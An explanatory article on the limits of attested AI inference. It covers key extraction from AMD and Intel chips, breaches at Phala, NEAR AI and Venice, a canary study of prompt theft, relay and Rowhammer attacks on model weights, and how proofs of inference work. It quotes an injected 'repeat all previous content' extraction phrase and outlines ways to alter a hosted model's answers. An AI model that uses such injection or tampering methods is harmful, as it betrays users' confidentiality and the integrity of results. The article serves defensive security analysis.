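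On AMD's recent Zen 5 processors, the group extracted signing keys that a standard cryptographic library was using inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the host's software, but it doesn't hide the signals on the memory wires. These were the application's keys rather than AMD's attestation key. Stealing such a key would still let an attacker cheat a flood contract that registers the machine's own signing key once and then accepts every forecast signed with it.

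### BadFuse needs no physical access

AMD designed its signing keys so that a thief who breaks old firmware can't pretend to run new firmware. The design starts from a secret root seed in the chip and hashes it repeatedly. In simplified form:

seed₂₅₅ = root seed

seedₙ₋₁ = H(seedₙ)

Firmware with security version 20 receives seed₂₀. It can calculate seed₁₉ by hashing seed₂₀, but it would have to reverse the hash to find seed₂₁. Someone who steals the secrets of version 20 can therefore sign as version 20 or older, but a checker who requires version 21 will reject the report. The root seed must stay secret, because anyone who has it can calculate the key for every version.

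Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Their first attack, MilanLaunchy, runs unauthorised code on the security processor under old firmware, using a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. The second, BadFuse, exploits AMD's failure to properly restrict writing to the fuses that store the seed, although it had restricted reading them. With the seed, an attacker can forge a valid report for any firmware version.

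To do this, an attacker needs full control of the host's software and the ability to replace the firmware, but doesn't need to open the server. Server administrators can often replace firmware remotely, so an intruder who has taken over a machine might have both, even in a well-guarded data centre.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls the first step a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that modern firmware prevents. When Shen and Qin reported BadFuse in April 2026, AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action, because the attack depends on MilanLaunchy and therefore on a flaw already disclosed.

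That answer is reasonable for an owner who keeps the firmware current and wants to block outsiders. But a compromised host can install old firmware, and Shen and Qin found that the chip's permanent startup code doesn't prevent this. The 2021 mitigation lets a remote user see from the attestation that the firmware is old, but a host with the root seed can sign a report that falsely lists the firmware as new.

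Shen and Qin propose changes including write protection for the fuses and a different way of deriving the keys. These could protect future chips, but they can't make the seed of a compromised Milan chip secret again. The simplest precaution is for the flood contract to reject the whole Milan family, which it can identify from AMD's certificates. The result does not establish that later generations have the same flaw.

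### Physical attacks and the vendors' threat model

Intel says its memory encryption was never meant to stop someone with an interposer, and it did not issue a CVE, a public vulnerability identifier, for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the newer attack of that name. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the researchers behind Battering RAM the same answer.

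The companies sometimes go further than their threat models require. In late 2025, AMD released updates for another flaw that it considered out of scope, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. Intel recommends an integrity-checking mode on its newer processors as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. That mode detects some memory tampering but doesn't stop a device from monitoring memory traffic.

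Asad and colleagues point out that the cloud company running the hypervisor usually owns the building too. Under the threat model, it is untrusted as the hypervisor's operator but trusted as the building's owner. This makes sense if the attacker is a remote hacker, or an administrator who has passwords but can't enter the server room. Large data centres have guards, biometric locks and cameras, and a physical attack there would probably need several people to keep quiet. The damage to a big cloud company's reputation would also cost it far more than an insurer could offer it to change one flood forecast.

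The argument is much weaker if the host is a small firm with one rack of servers and the insurer has bribed its owner, who can open the server at any time. A remote checker can't tell this case from the first, because an ordinary attestation doesn't include the chip's location. *Physical integrity* points out that a TDX quote from a rented server looks the same as one from an attacker's garage.

Chuang and colleagues found that many blockchain projects use these environments to avoid trusting the operator. The vendors' position is consistent with what they promised, but it doesn't support that use. Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer quoted in *Physical integrity*, says trying to remove the host from the parties one must trust is a bad idea. In Glaze's view, confidential computing is useful because it makes it too technically difficult for anyone to force a cloud company to hand over customers'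 data. That helps privacy, but the warehouse owner is worried about a host that wants to cheat.

### Proving where the machine is

One response to physical attacks is to ask for evidence that the server is in a guarded building. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) combines the processor's attestation with a statement from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security component that records which software started on a server. The cloud company certifies the TPM's identity. The processor's attestation covers the TPM's signing key, and the checker compares the startup measurements in both statements, so a host can't simply combine an attestation from an unguarded machine with a TPM statement from a real data centre.

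The group built a prototype on Intel TDX servers in Google's cloud. It can't yet use AMD's chips in the same way, because SEV-SNP lacks the run-time measurement registers that the method needs. The design treats the data centre as a trusted third party because, the group argues, cheating would cost the provider more in lost business than it could gain. This could work for the flood contract if the insurer and the owner both trusted the cloud company, but the company's certificate adds little if the company itself is suspected of cheating.

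The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project, is building a register of chips and their locations. Independent organisations manage it together, and a majority must approve each addition. The owner would have to trust those organisations instead of one cloud company. When *Physical integrity* appeared, only the simplest level of checking was operating, in which people visit a data centre and confirm that a particular chip is there. Smart contracts couldn't yet query the register. A visit shows only where the chip was that day, so the witnesses must assume that nobody moves or opens the server afterwards.

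Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes a simpler method in which the organisation that manages a server signs the unique identifier of the server's processor. The checker first verifies the attestation in the usual way, then looks for the same identifier in the organisation's certificate. If an attacker extracts a key from a chip outside the organisation's servers, the chip maker's certificate still ties the key to that chip, whose identifier the organisation never signed.

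The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests, while Sakurai cites about 300 to 550 milliseconds for a TPM's statement alone. The prototype handles chips from Intel and AMD and a software emulation of Arm's forthcoming design. Intel offers a similar mechanism called Platform Ownership Endorsements, but only for its own processors. AMD has an alternative signing key, the VLEK, which identifies the cloud provider instead of the individual chip. AMD intends it only for cloud companies.

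TEE Anchor assumes that attackers can't physically reach the organisation's machines. Sakurai doesn't cover poor management or supply-chain tampering, and makes the organisation responsible for both. In the flood case, if the host signed, it would be vouching for itself. The host's landlord could sign instead, but the building's staff would then have to stop the host from opening its own server.

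Location evidence doesn't stop BadFuse either, because an intruder can carry out the attack remotely. A chip whose root seed has leaked still has a genuine identifier and address.

Cloud companies differ in how much of this evidence they supply. According to *Physical integrity*, attestations from Amazon's Nitro system and Microsoft's Azure include the operator's signature. Attestations from Google's ordinary TDX machines did not at the time, so somebody could run Google's published firmware at home and get a quote that appeared to come from Google's cloud. Google was reportedly working on a fix. Amazon's system doesn't encrypt memory and openly depends on trust in Amazon. The post concludes that customers of all three have to trust the operator.

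### Closing the door to strangers

Blockchain networks mostly responded to the attacks by restricting who can join. *Physical integrity* reports that every network that published a response either already had controls beyond attestation or added them. Secret Network now lets machines on Azure join without individual approval, but other machines must be on an approved list or be approved by a vote. WireTap's researchers had recommended requiring such permission.

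A list of approved operators is easy to put in a smart contract, and it would stop a stranger with a stolen key. But whoever maintains the list decides who can produce forecasts, and an operator already on it can still cheat. If the insurer controlled the list, the owner would again have to trust the insurer.

Using several operators reduces this risk. The contract could require three unrelated hosts, in different countries and with different makes of chip, to run the flood model on the same readings. If their results differed, it would hold the payment and call an adjuster. As *Physical integrity* notes, one honest operator is enough to reveal a wrong result. But using more operators increases the risk to secrets, because someone could steal the research firm's weights from any operator that holds them.

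Revocation removes a chip from use after someone discovers that its key has leaked. The chip maker can revoke a chip, but Sakurai expects this to take time, so TEE Anchor lets the managing organisation publish its own revocation list. The checker then relies on the chip maker or the organisation to report leaks honestly and to notice them, which is hard to do when an attack leaves no trace. An organisation that buys used servers can also reset an Intel platform's identity, so that keys stolen by a previous owner no longer match the platform's current endorsement.

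Better memory encryption would solve more of the problem without adding a local gatekeeper. With fresh randomness in each write, identical data would no longer look identical when encrypted, and integrity checks would expose old or misplaced data. According to SecurityWeek, the remedies that WireTap's researchers propose include non-deterministic encryption, faster memory, and hiding the signature inside the quote. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update. Sakurai doesn't think waiting for new hardware is realistic in 2026, partly because Intel dropped its stronger design for performance reasons.

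Even with new encryption, the checker would still have to trust the chip maker's design and the factories that made the chip. Researchers are also working on open hardware that outsiders can inspect. Its signing keys depend on tiny physical variations in the chip, and probing the chip tends to destroy the keys. This work will probably take years, according to *Physical integrity*.

### Old records after a key leaks

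Suppose an inspector opens the host's server on 20 May and finds an interposer. The ledger contains a forecast for every morning since January, each with an attestation signed with the same chip's key. The inspector can't use the signatures to tell which attestations are forged.

The ledger's timestamps expose backdated reports. A thief who stole the key in May could produce a report dated 14 January, but everyone can see that no such report was on the ledger in January. If the key leaked at a known time *t*, records posted before *t* keep their value as evidence, and later records need other support.

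Timestamps do not help against a host that already had the key on the morning of 14 March. It could receive the nonce at 06:05, forge a report containing it and post the result at 06:40, and all the times would be correct even though the report was false.

The date of a leak is often unknown, so auditors have to work with a range:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 January | An independent inspector finds the server clean and seals it |
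| 14 March | The host posts a forecast of 0.79 |
| 20 May | Another inspector finds the interposer |

If the first inspection was sound and the key had not already leaked, the leak happened between 5 January and 20 May. The forecast of 14 March falls inside this period, so its timestamp can't show whether it is genuine. A data centre's access log might show that nobody touched the server until 2 April. That would rule out a physical attack before the March forecast, but not a remote one like BadFuse. The log would have to come from someone other than the host, and posting its hash to a ledger every day would make later changes detectable.

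It isn't safe to start the range on the day researchers publish an attack, because somebody else might have found the weakness first. TEE.fail became public on 28 October 2025, but the weakness had been in the processors since Intel sold them. Firmware updates can narrow the range when they give the chip a new key that the attacker can't calculate. They don't help after BadFuse, because an attacker with the root seed can calculate the keys for past and future firmware versions.

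Auditors also need to know which records to doubt. If the host keeps each full attestation and its certificates, auditors can identify every forecast from the compromised chip. AMD's VLEK makes this harder, because its certificate doesn't identify the chip. The contract could require the host to commit separately to the chip's identifier, but once the signing key has leaked, the host could falsify the identifier too.

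An insurer that owes 50,000 euros on a genuine forecast of 0.83 might also use a leaked key as an excuse to claim that somebody forged it, and a host might even leak its own key to cast doubt on records it regrets. A timestamp from before the earliest possible date of the leak disproves that claim. For records dated within the range of possible leak dates, the parties need to agree in advance who has to prove what.

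Once secrets leak, the damage can't be undone. If the research firm released its weights to a machine with a forged attestation, revoking the key won't get them back. Encrypted entries on a public ledger are also at risk, because anyone who kept copies can read them once the decryption key leaks.

A disputed forecast is easier to check. The record of 14 March fixes the model, the readings and the random seed, so an auditor who has the weights and the original readings can rerun the forecast without relying on the stolen key. If the result is 0.83, the host posted a false number. By then the contract will have refused to pay, so its terms must let the owner reopen the claim and collect from the host's deposit.

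## How can a system fail although its attestation is genuine?

An attacker who can't forge an attestation can look for something it doesn't cover. A genuine attestation identifies the software that a machine loaded, but that software may contain a bug, the user's prompt may go to a different server, or somebody may alter the memory after launch. In November 2026, gaps of this kind came to light at Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, three companies that sell attested inference.

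### Two million prompts with bait in them

The trouble at Phala is connected with a study by the industrial security company Dragos of who reads the prompts that people send to AI services, which Moore (2026) describes in *Three breaches, endless leaks*. Between July and November, the researchers sent about two million prompts, each containing a unique web link and fake login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account. Security researchers call such bait a canary token. Each planted secret could be learned only from its prompt, so any use of it showed that somebody had read that prompt.

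The researchers found signs of theft at three unnamed inference providers, none of which knew about it until the researchers told them. In the largest theft, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the thief took every request the researchers sent during a few short periods in late October and tried some of the keys in them within hours. The stolen requests included some that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the thief must have been copying traffic as it arrived. Some requests stolen elsewhere carried a "zero data retention" flag, which is supposed to stop the provider from storing the prompt after processing it.

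Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On a marketplace that sends requests to the cheapest seller, some sellers turned on logging and stored the prompts they received. One routing service secretly forwarded part of its traffic to that marketplace. The researchers also traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems they couldn't identify and a seller that adds about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt.

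A Chinese AI lab, also unnamed, fetched the links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax separately admitted that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax has disabled the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed.

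OpenRouter, the model marketplace that carried much of this traffic, responded on 22 November. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. The company is adapting the canary method for continuous use and checking whether providers forward requests to third parties. It found no breach of its own systems.

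OpenRouter had still not named the three by 1 December. Miller lists them as "apparently" Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala, based on a post on X. They may not be the same three that Dragos found to be breached.

Canaries detect only readers who act on what they read. They would have missed a thief who never tried a key, or one who only altered answers.

### Phala: the protection was off

Phala sells only inference that runs in trusted execution environments, so a thief on its network should have seen only encrypted prompts. But Miller reports that the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, which made the hardware protection ineffective. The thief got into Phala's systems through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected environment. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had previously reported similar problems, in which Phala's live traffic passed through software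 left in bypass mode.

A report from a correctly configured Phala machine would have been genuine but irrelevant to these prompts. To guard against this, the customer's software has to require evidence from the machine that will decrypt the prompt, and send nothing if a bypass setting is on. Someone who reaches the model through an ordinary gateway can't do this, because every company along the route can read the whole prompt. Most of Phala's traffic came through OpenRouter, so most of its users probably relied on a check they didn't make themselves.

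An earlier break-in at Phala had a different cause. Phala (2026) reports that on 1 June an attacker used a bug in the company's cloud-management service to edit other customers' protected machines. Parts of the service accepted changes without checking who owned the machine. The attacker replaced a script that runs before launch with one that copied out the machine's secrets. Saving the change restarted the machine, which ran the new script.

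If the measurement covers that script, a report requested after the restart would contain an unfamiliar value. A customer who last checked the machine in May would miss it.

### NEAR AI: a flaw inside the protected machine

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that serves the company's models, and ran code inside one of its inference servers even though the protection was on. On 8 November, the intruder could have watched that server process requests, including those in confidential mode.

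Miller traces the break-in to two faults. SGLang has a control function for updating a model's weights, which can turn the data it receives into running code. An administrator's password is supposed to protect this function, but NEAR AI had never set one. The only remaining protection was NEAR AI's proxy, the program that receives requests from outside, and a bug in the proxy let the intruder through.

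From the server, the intruder reached other parts of the company's infrastructure and downloaded account details for about 100 users. The intruder also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system that had no hardware protection. NEAR AI has since fixed the flaw on all its servers and replaced the affected credentials.

None of this required a false attestation. The machine had loaded the software that NEAR AI intended to run, including the flaw, and the intruder's code arrived later, as a request. The design of AMD's protected machines openly allows for this, since the threat model, as Asad and colleagues describe it, assumes that AMD and the customer's own software are trustworthy. The hardware keeps the host out of the machine's memory, but it can't distinguish a harmless request from one that takes over the program inside.

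### Venice: the response key was outside the encryption

Venice is a reseller that passes its customers' encrypted prompts to protected machines. The customer's software encrypts the prompt so that only the protected machine can read it, and sends its own public key, which the machine uses to encrypt the answer. KTibow, a security researcher, found that the software sends this key next to the encrypted prompt instead of inside it.

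Venice's server rewrites that part of the message on every request, so an insider at Venice or an intruder on its servers could insert another key. The protected machine would then encrypt the answer for the wrong person. KTibow reported a weakness, whereas Phala and NEAR AI suffered actual break-ins.

The attestation can identify the machine and the software that encrypts the answer, but it doesn't verify a key that somebody else supplies with a request. The customer's software could fix this by putting the response key inside the encrypted prompt. Venice could still replace the whole message, but it couldn't read the customer's question or redirect the answer.

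### Stolen prompts and altered answers

The damage that the companies and researchers have reported is nearly all to confidentiality. Several of the same gaps could also have let someone change the model or its answers:

| Case | What outsiders read, or could have read | Could they have changed the model or its answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Phala, June | Secrets on other customers' machines | Yes, because they chose a script that ran there |
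| Phala, November | Prompts | Unclear, because canaries detect only reading |
| NEAR AI | Requests on one server, account details, agents' chat histories | Yes, because they could run code on the server that ran the model |
| Venice | Answers | Yes, if the customer's software didn't check a signature on the answer |
| The seller adding hidden tokens | Prompts | Yes, and the seller did change what the model received |

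In the Venice entry, a person who had decrypted the answer could edit it and encrypt the edited version for the customer, because anyone can encrypt a message with the customer's public key. A signature from the protected machine would expose the change. KTibow also warned that Venice or Phala could insert "repeat all previous content" into a conversation and read the result. A company that can do that can presumably insert other instructions, so even a correctly signed answer could be a response to a prompt the company had altered.

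For the flood contract, the loss of privacy would matter little, since the readings and the forecast are public. A flaw like the one at NEAR AI would be much more serious, because an intruder inside the protected machine could wait until the server had hashed the approved weights and then replace them in memory, or change the result from 0.83 to 0.79 just before the server signed it. The contract would then receive a false forecast with a genuine attestation, the right model hash and a valid signature.

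### What the volunteer auditors caught and missed

Providers of attested inference often publish their code so that outsiders can check what the attested software does. After the break-in, NEAR AI again pointed out that its code, dependencies and configuration files remain public. Most of the outsiders who check are volunteers.

Reviews by teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, came close to preventing the attack on NEAR AI. Since July, teemoon has published reviews of every NEAR AI software image. It noted in August that SGLang's control functions required no password, and in September that only the proxy kept outside requests from reaching them. But by its own account, teemoon missed both flaws that the attack combined: one of the functions could run code, and the proxy had a bug.

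Since March, volunteers had reviewed the part of Venice's encryption code containing the weakness four times without finding what KTibow later reported. Miller did one of these reviews and acknowledges missing the weakness. Juraj Bednar, who had built a tool for encrypting prompts to Venice, did two.

Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these three services. The security firm zkSecurity examined dstack, a shared component, in 2025. Miller also knows of no private inference provider that offers a bug bounty (a standing cash reward for reporting flaws) for this software.

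Meta paid Trail of Bits to audit the private AI service in WhatsApp. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes start-up settings that the measurement didn't cover. A malicious employee could have used one of them to load extra code, perhaps to copy every message to a secret server, and the attestation would still have been valid. Meta now rejects dangerous settings. Trail of Bits concludes that a protected environment must either measure each thing it loads or treat it as hostile.

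One successful audit suggests that publishing code is a poor substitute for paying somebody to attack it, though it doesn't prove that professionals would have caught the other flaws. Public code and logs let outsiders establish which software ran and look for faults in it, and KTibow and teemoon would have had much less to work with without them. But publishing them doesn't ensure that anyone looks hard enough or that the company acts on a warning. In two of the three November cases, an outsider had reported part of the problem in advance. Publication also helps attackers, who could read the configuration file with the missing password as easily as an auditor could.

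"Anyone can verify it" is therefore a reasonable claim about which code is running, but it has so far been unreliable as a claim that the code is safe. Before relying on such a service, the insurer and the warehouse owner should ask who has examined the exact version in use, what they tested, and what happened to the problems they found.

### Relay: one machine's report, another machine's answer

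In a relay attack, an attacker presents a genuine report from one machine as if it came from another. Suppose the host owns two machines. Machine A is protected and runs the approved flood model. Machine B is an ordinary server that posts a forecast from an edited model along with A's fresh report.

Binding A's key to the report normally prevents this, but there are at least three ways to lose that protection.

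The simplest failure is to check the report but not the key. A customer's software might download a report from A, find it valid, and send the prompt over an encrypted connection that ends at B. The connection may look secure because B has an ordinary web certificate, but nothing ties the connection to the report.

The private key may also leak from A. An intruder who could run code inside A, as one did at NEAR AI, might copy the key and use it on B while A continued to supply fresh reports. Unlike in a theft of the chip's signing key, A's chip is sound and all its reports are true, so revoking the chip would not solve the problem. A's operator would have to fix the flaw and create a new key, and checkers would have to reject the old one.

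Finally, A may sign results that it didn't compute. Many services put a proxy in front of the machines that run the models. If the proxy is in a protected environment but forwards the readings to an unprotected server, its attestation is accurate but covers only the proxy. When the server returns 0.79, the proxy signs it with the correct key. To prevent this, the proxy's code must require an attestation from the next machine and stop if there isn't one, and somebody has to read the code to confirm that it does.

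Evidence that A is in a guarded building wouldn't stop a relay either, unless the customer also knew that A, not B, produced the answer.

### Memory that changes after the measurement

A launch measurement describes memory only at launch. Attackers can change the contents later in several ways, some of which don't require taking over any software.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports an attack that makes the processor accept old encrypted data in place of current data. The attacker needs control of the server and an interposer on its memory. In the flood case, the approved program might try to read this morning's level at gauge 3 from memory and get yesterday's. The launch measurement would stay the same, and a check on the readings when they arrived would have succeeded.

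The weights of a large model are usually in the GPU's memory, where an attacker may be able to corrupt them by a method called Rowhammer. Memory chips store bits as electric charges arranged in rows, and reading some rows repeatedly can disturb the charge in a neighbouring row until a bit flips. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) first demonstrated this on an NVIDIA GPU. A program that shared an RTX A6000 workstation card with the victim's program caused eight bit flips.

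One flip was enough to reduce an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80% to less than 1%. The reason is the way computers store weights. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent E and ten for a fraction M:

weight = ± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + M/1024)

A weight of 0.5 has E = 14, or 01110 in binary, and M = 0. The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits:

| Bit that flips | New weight |
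|---|---|
| Last bit of the fraction | 0.5005 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| First bit of the exponent | 32,768 |

The first change would hardly affect a forecast. The last multiplies the weight by 65,536, and a number that large can overwhelm the rest of the model's calculations. The file on disk is still intact, so a fresh hash of it would match the commitment.

Breaking a model in this way is easier than making it give a specific output. A bribed host needs the model to output 0.79 on one particular morning, but a broken flood model might give 0 or an error message every day. Later work suggests that attackers can gain finer control. In 2026, the Toronto group followed GPUHammer with GPUBreach, which flips bits in the tables that determine which program can use which part of the GPU's memory. The attacking program can then read and write other programs' data, so it could set one of the model's weights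 to a chosen value.

These experiments don't show that anyone can corrupt an attested model today. The A6000 has no confidential computing mode, and data-centre GPUs that do, such as the H100, use a different kind of memory with built-in error correction. An operator can also reduce the risk by giving each customer a whole GPU, because the attack needs a program running on the same card.

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores check bits with each group of data bits. The usual kind repairs one flipped bit in a group and detects two, so it would have corrected the single flips in the Toronto experiment. NVIDIA recommends switching it on, but it is off by default on the A6000, where the researchers found that it slowed AI programs by up to 10% and took up about 6% of the memory. ECC can miss three or more flips in the same group. It also doesn't help against someone who changes a weight through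 an ordinary write, because the hardware then calculates new check bits to match.

Hashing the weights again during operation can catch both kinds of change if the software hashes the copy in the GPU's memory and not the file on disk. If it does this once an hour, a change can go unnoticed for up to an hour, and an attacker who restores the original weights before the next check avoids detection. Large models are slow to hash, so checking more often reduces this risk but adds delay.

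The flood model is small and runs once a day, so its host could hash the weights immediately before and after each forecast. Two matching hashes would rule out lasting damage to the weights. They wouldn't help if an intruder controlled the hashing program, since it could report the old hash every time. They would also miss a bit flip in one of the numbers the model computes between the readings and the forecast. Finding such an error requires checking the calculation itself, either with a proof of inference or by running the model again on another machine.

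## How can a mathematical proof show that a model computed an answer?

Proofs of inference are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. A simple example is a test for matrix multiplication that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and each entry of the product AB combines a row of A with a column of B. Suppose a host multiplies A by B and claims that the answer is C:

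```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
```

The bottom right entry, for instance, is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. Instead of recomputing all four entries, the checker picks a random vector, say r = (1, 2), and multiplies both sides by it:

Br = (17, 23), so A(Br) = (63, 143)

Cr = (63, 143)

The results match. If the host had changed the 50 to 51, Cr would be (63, 145), and the checker would reject the answer.

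The vector (1, 0) would miss this error because it multiplies the second column of C by zero, so both sides come to (19, 43) whether the last entry is 50 or 51. If the checker chose every entry of r from 0 and 1, this would happen half the time, so proof systems choose from a much larger set. They calculate in a *finite field*, which here means picking a large prime number p and keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. Solberg uses p = 2,130,706,433, so the chance that the second entry of r is zero is one in about 2.1 billion.

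The same limit applies to any error. Suppose a row of the false answer is wrong by d₁ and d₂, where d₂ is not zero. The test misses the error only if d₁r₁ + d₂r₂ = 0, and for any r₁, exactly one of the p possible values of r₂ makes this true.

The checker has to choose r after the host has fixed its answer. A host who knew in advance that r would be (1, 2) could change the bottom row of C to (45, 49), which also gives 143.

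Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, while the test takes 3n². The language model Qwen2.5-32B represents each token with 5,120 numbers. For 5,120 × 5,120 matrices, the test takes about 1,700 times fewer multiplications.

### From one product to a whole network

A neural network mostly multiplies matrices. The flood model might multiply its four readings by a matrix of weights, apply a simple function to each result, multiply by another matrix, and so on until it produces a probability. A language model does much the same with far larger matrices.

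Freivalds' test alone is not enough to check a hosted model, because the checker would have to download every entry of A, B and C, including the secret weights and all the intermediate results. The sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund and colleagues published in 1992, lets the checker test a long sum while seeing only a few numbers. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains that many proof systems for neural networks build on sumcheck because it suits calculations arranged in layers.

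### Sumcheck, round by round

Suppose one step of the flood model multiplies the four river levels, in tenths of a metre, by the secret weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, then adds the results:

21 × 1 + 24 × 2 + 29 × 3 + 31 × 4 = 280

The host claims that the total is 280. To prove it, the host first numbers the gauges in binary, as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Two formulas then give the reading and the weight for each gauge:

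a(x, y) = 21 + 8x + 3y − xy

w(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y

For gauge 4, x and y are both 1, so the formulas give 31 and 4. The claim is now that g(x, y) = a(x, y) × w(x, y) adds up to 280 over the four gauges. The formulas also have values at points such as (2, 3), where there is no gauge, and the protocol uses these values.

In the first round, the host adds up g over both values of y, leaves x open, and sends the result:

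g₁(x) = g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 69 + 112x + 30x²

The checker confirms that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 69 + 211 = 280. It then picks a random value for x, say 2, and computes g₁(2) = 413. The host now has to show that g(2, 0) + g(2, 1) = 413, which is a sum of two terms instead of four.

In the second round, the host sends:

g₂(y) = g(2, y) = 185 + 42y + y²

The checker confirms that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 185 + 228 = 413, picks a random value for y, say 3, and computes g₂(3) = 320. No sum remains, so the checker can compare this number with the product of the original formulas, a(2, 3) × w(2, 3) = 40 × 8 = 320.

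Suppose the host falsely claims a total of 281. The true g₁ doesn't add up to 281, so the host has to send a different polynomial, such as 69 + 113x + 30x². This passes the first check, because 69 + 212 = 281. But at x = 2 it gives 415 instead of 413, so the host must now defend another false total. It can send 185 + 44y + y², which adds up to 415, but at y = 3 this gives 326. The formulas still give 320, so the checker rejects the claim.

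A false claim by the host goes undetected only if a random number lands on a point where the false polynomial agrees with the true one. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the chance is at most 2/p in each round. In general, a sumcheck with n rounds and polynomials of degree d accepts a false claim with probability at most nd/p. In this example, the bound is 4/p, or about one in 530 million.

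Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. For a matrix product, the checker asks for the value of C's formula at a random point, and sumcheck reduces the claim to one value of A's formula and one of B's. In a typical layer, one of these matrices contains the weights and the other comes from the previous layer. The host proves the value from the previous layer in the same way, working back from the answer to the river readings, which the checker already has.

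### Steps that are not sums and products

Sumcheck works on polynomials, which contain only addition and multiplication. Neural networks also round numbers and apply functions such as ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. These steps long took the most resources to prove, according to Hao, Chen and colleagues in *Scalable Zero-knowledge Proofs for Non-linear Functions in Machine Learning*.

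A common solution is a public table that lists every permitted input with its output. The host proves that each pair it used is in the table. For ReLU on integer inputs from −2 to 2, the table contains (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The checker turns each pair into one number by multiplying the output by a random number and adding the input. If the random number is 10, the table becomes −2, −1, 0, 11, 22.

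Suppose the network applied ReLU to 2, −1 and 2 again. It used the entries 22, −1 and 22. The host commits to how often it used each entry, and the checker picks a random number Z and tests whether:

1/(Z − 22) + 1/(Z + 1) + 1/(Z − 22) = 2/(Z − 22) + 1/(Z + 1)

The left side has a fraction for each use, and the right side has a fraction for each table entry, multiplied by the number of times that entry is used. If the host had pretended that ReLU turns −1 into 1, the pair would become −1 + 10 = 9. The left side would contain 1/(Z − 9), which no combination of table entries can match except at a few values of Z. This method is called LogUp. The host can prove the sums of fractions with more sumchecks, so the checker doesn't have to add them up.

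Tables also help with rounding. To divide 143 by 16 and drop the remainder, the host shows that 143 = 16 × 8 + 15 and uses a table to prove that the remainder is between 0 and 15. Without the table, it could write 143 = 16 × 3 + 95 and claim that the answer is 3.

Finite fields can also let false claims pass, because numbers larger than p wrap around. If p were 101, a host could claim that 3 × 40 = 19, since 120 leaves a remainder of 19 when divided by 101. Solberg's system prevents this by limiting the size of every intermediate value. LogUp has the same weakness, because p copies of the forbidden fraction 1/(Z − 9) add up to zero. A run of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B needs about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times p, so the system splits them into groups of at most about a billion.

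### Tying the proof to the published weights

The last step of the sumcheck used w(2, 3) = 8, but the checker doesn't have the secret weights, so a dishonest host could supply whatever number made the multiplication come out right. Proof systems prevent this with a *polynomial commitment*, which fixes the weights and lets the host prove the value of the weights' formula at any point. An ordinary hash of the weights file wouldn't work, because the checker would need the whole file to use it.

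One way to do this is to fold the list of weights in half repeatedly. To find w(2, 3), the host first uses y = 3 and replaces each neighbouring pair with (1 − 3) × first + 3 × second:

(1, 2) becomes −2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 4

(3, 4) becomes −2 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 6

It then folds the new pair with x = 2:

(4, 6) becomes −1 × 4 + 2 × 6 = 8

This matches the 8 that the formula gave. The host has already committed to the first list, and it commits to each shorter list as it goes. The checker looks at random places in the lists to confirm that the host folded them correctly.

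Checking random places in a list of billions of weights is unlikely to find a single altered one, so the host stretches the list before committing to it. It treats k weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and records the polynomial's value at 2k points. Two different polynomials with k coefficients agree at no more than k − 1 points, so changing a single weight changes more than half of the stretched list. The commitment is the root of a Merkle tree over that list. The stretched lists can be folded too, and Solberg's checker examines 153 random places in each list of weights.

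### Replacing the live checker with a hash

So far, the checker has had to send random numbers to the host. A smart contract can't carry out such a long exchange, and a recording of one wouldn't convince anyone else, because the host and the checker could have agreed on the "random" numbers beforehand.

The Fiat-Shamir transform, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced in 1986, solves both problems by getting the random numbers from a hash function. In the sumcheck example, the first one would be:

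H(model commitment, readings, 280, "69 + 112x + 30x²")

The host can now produce the whole exchange alone and publish it as one file. Anyone can later recompute the hashes and repeat the checks. The host can't adjust its polynomial to suit the random number, because changing the polynomial changes the hash. The hash also has to cover the claimed total, or the host could learn the random number first and then choose a false total to fit, much as it could with the row (45, 49).

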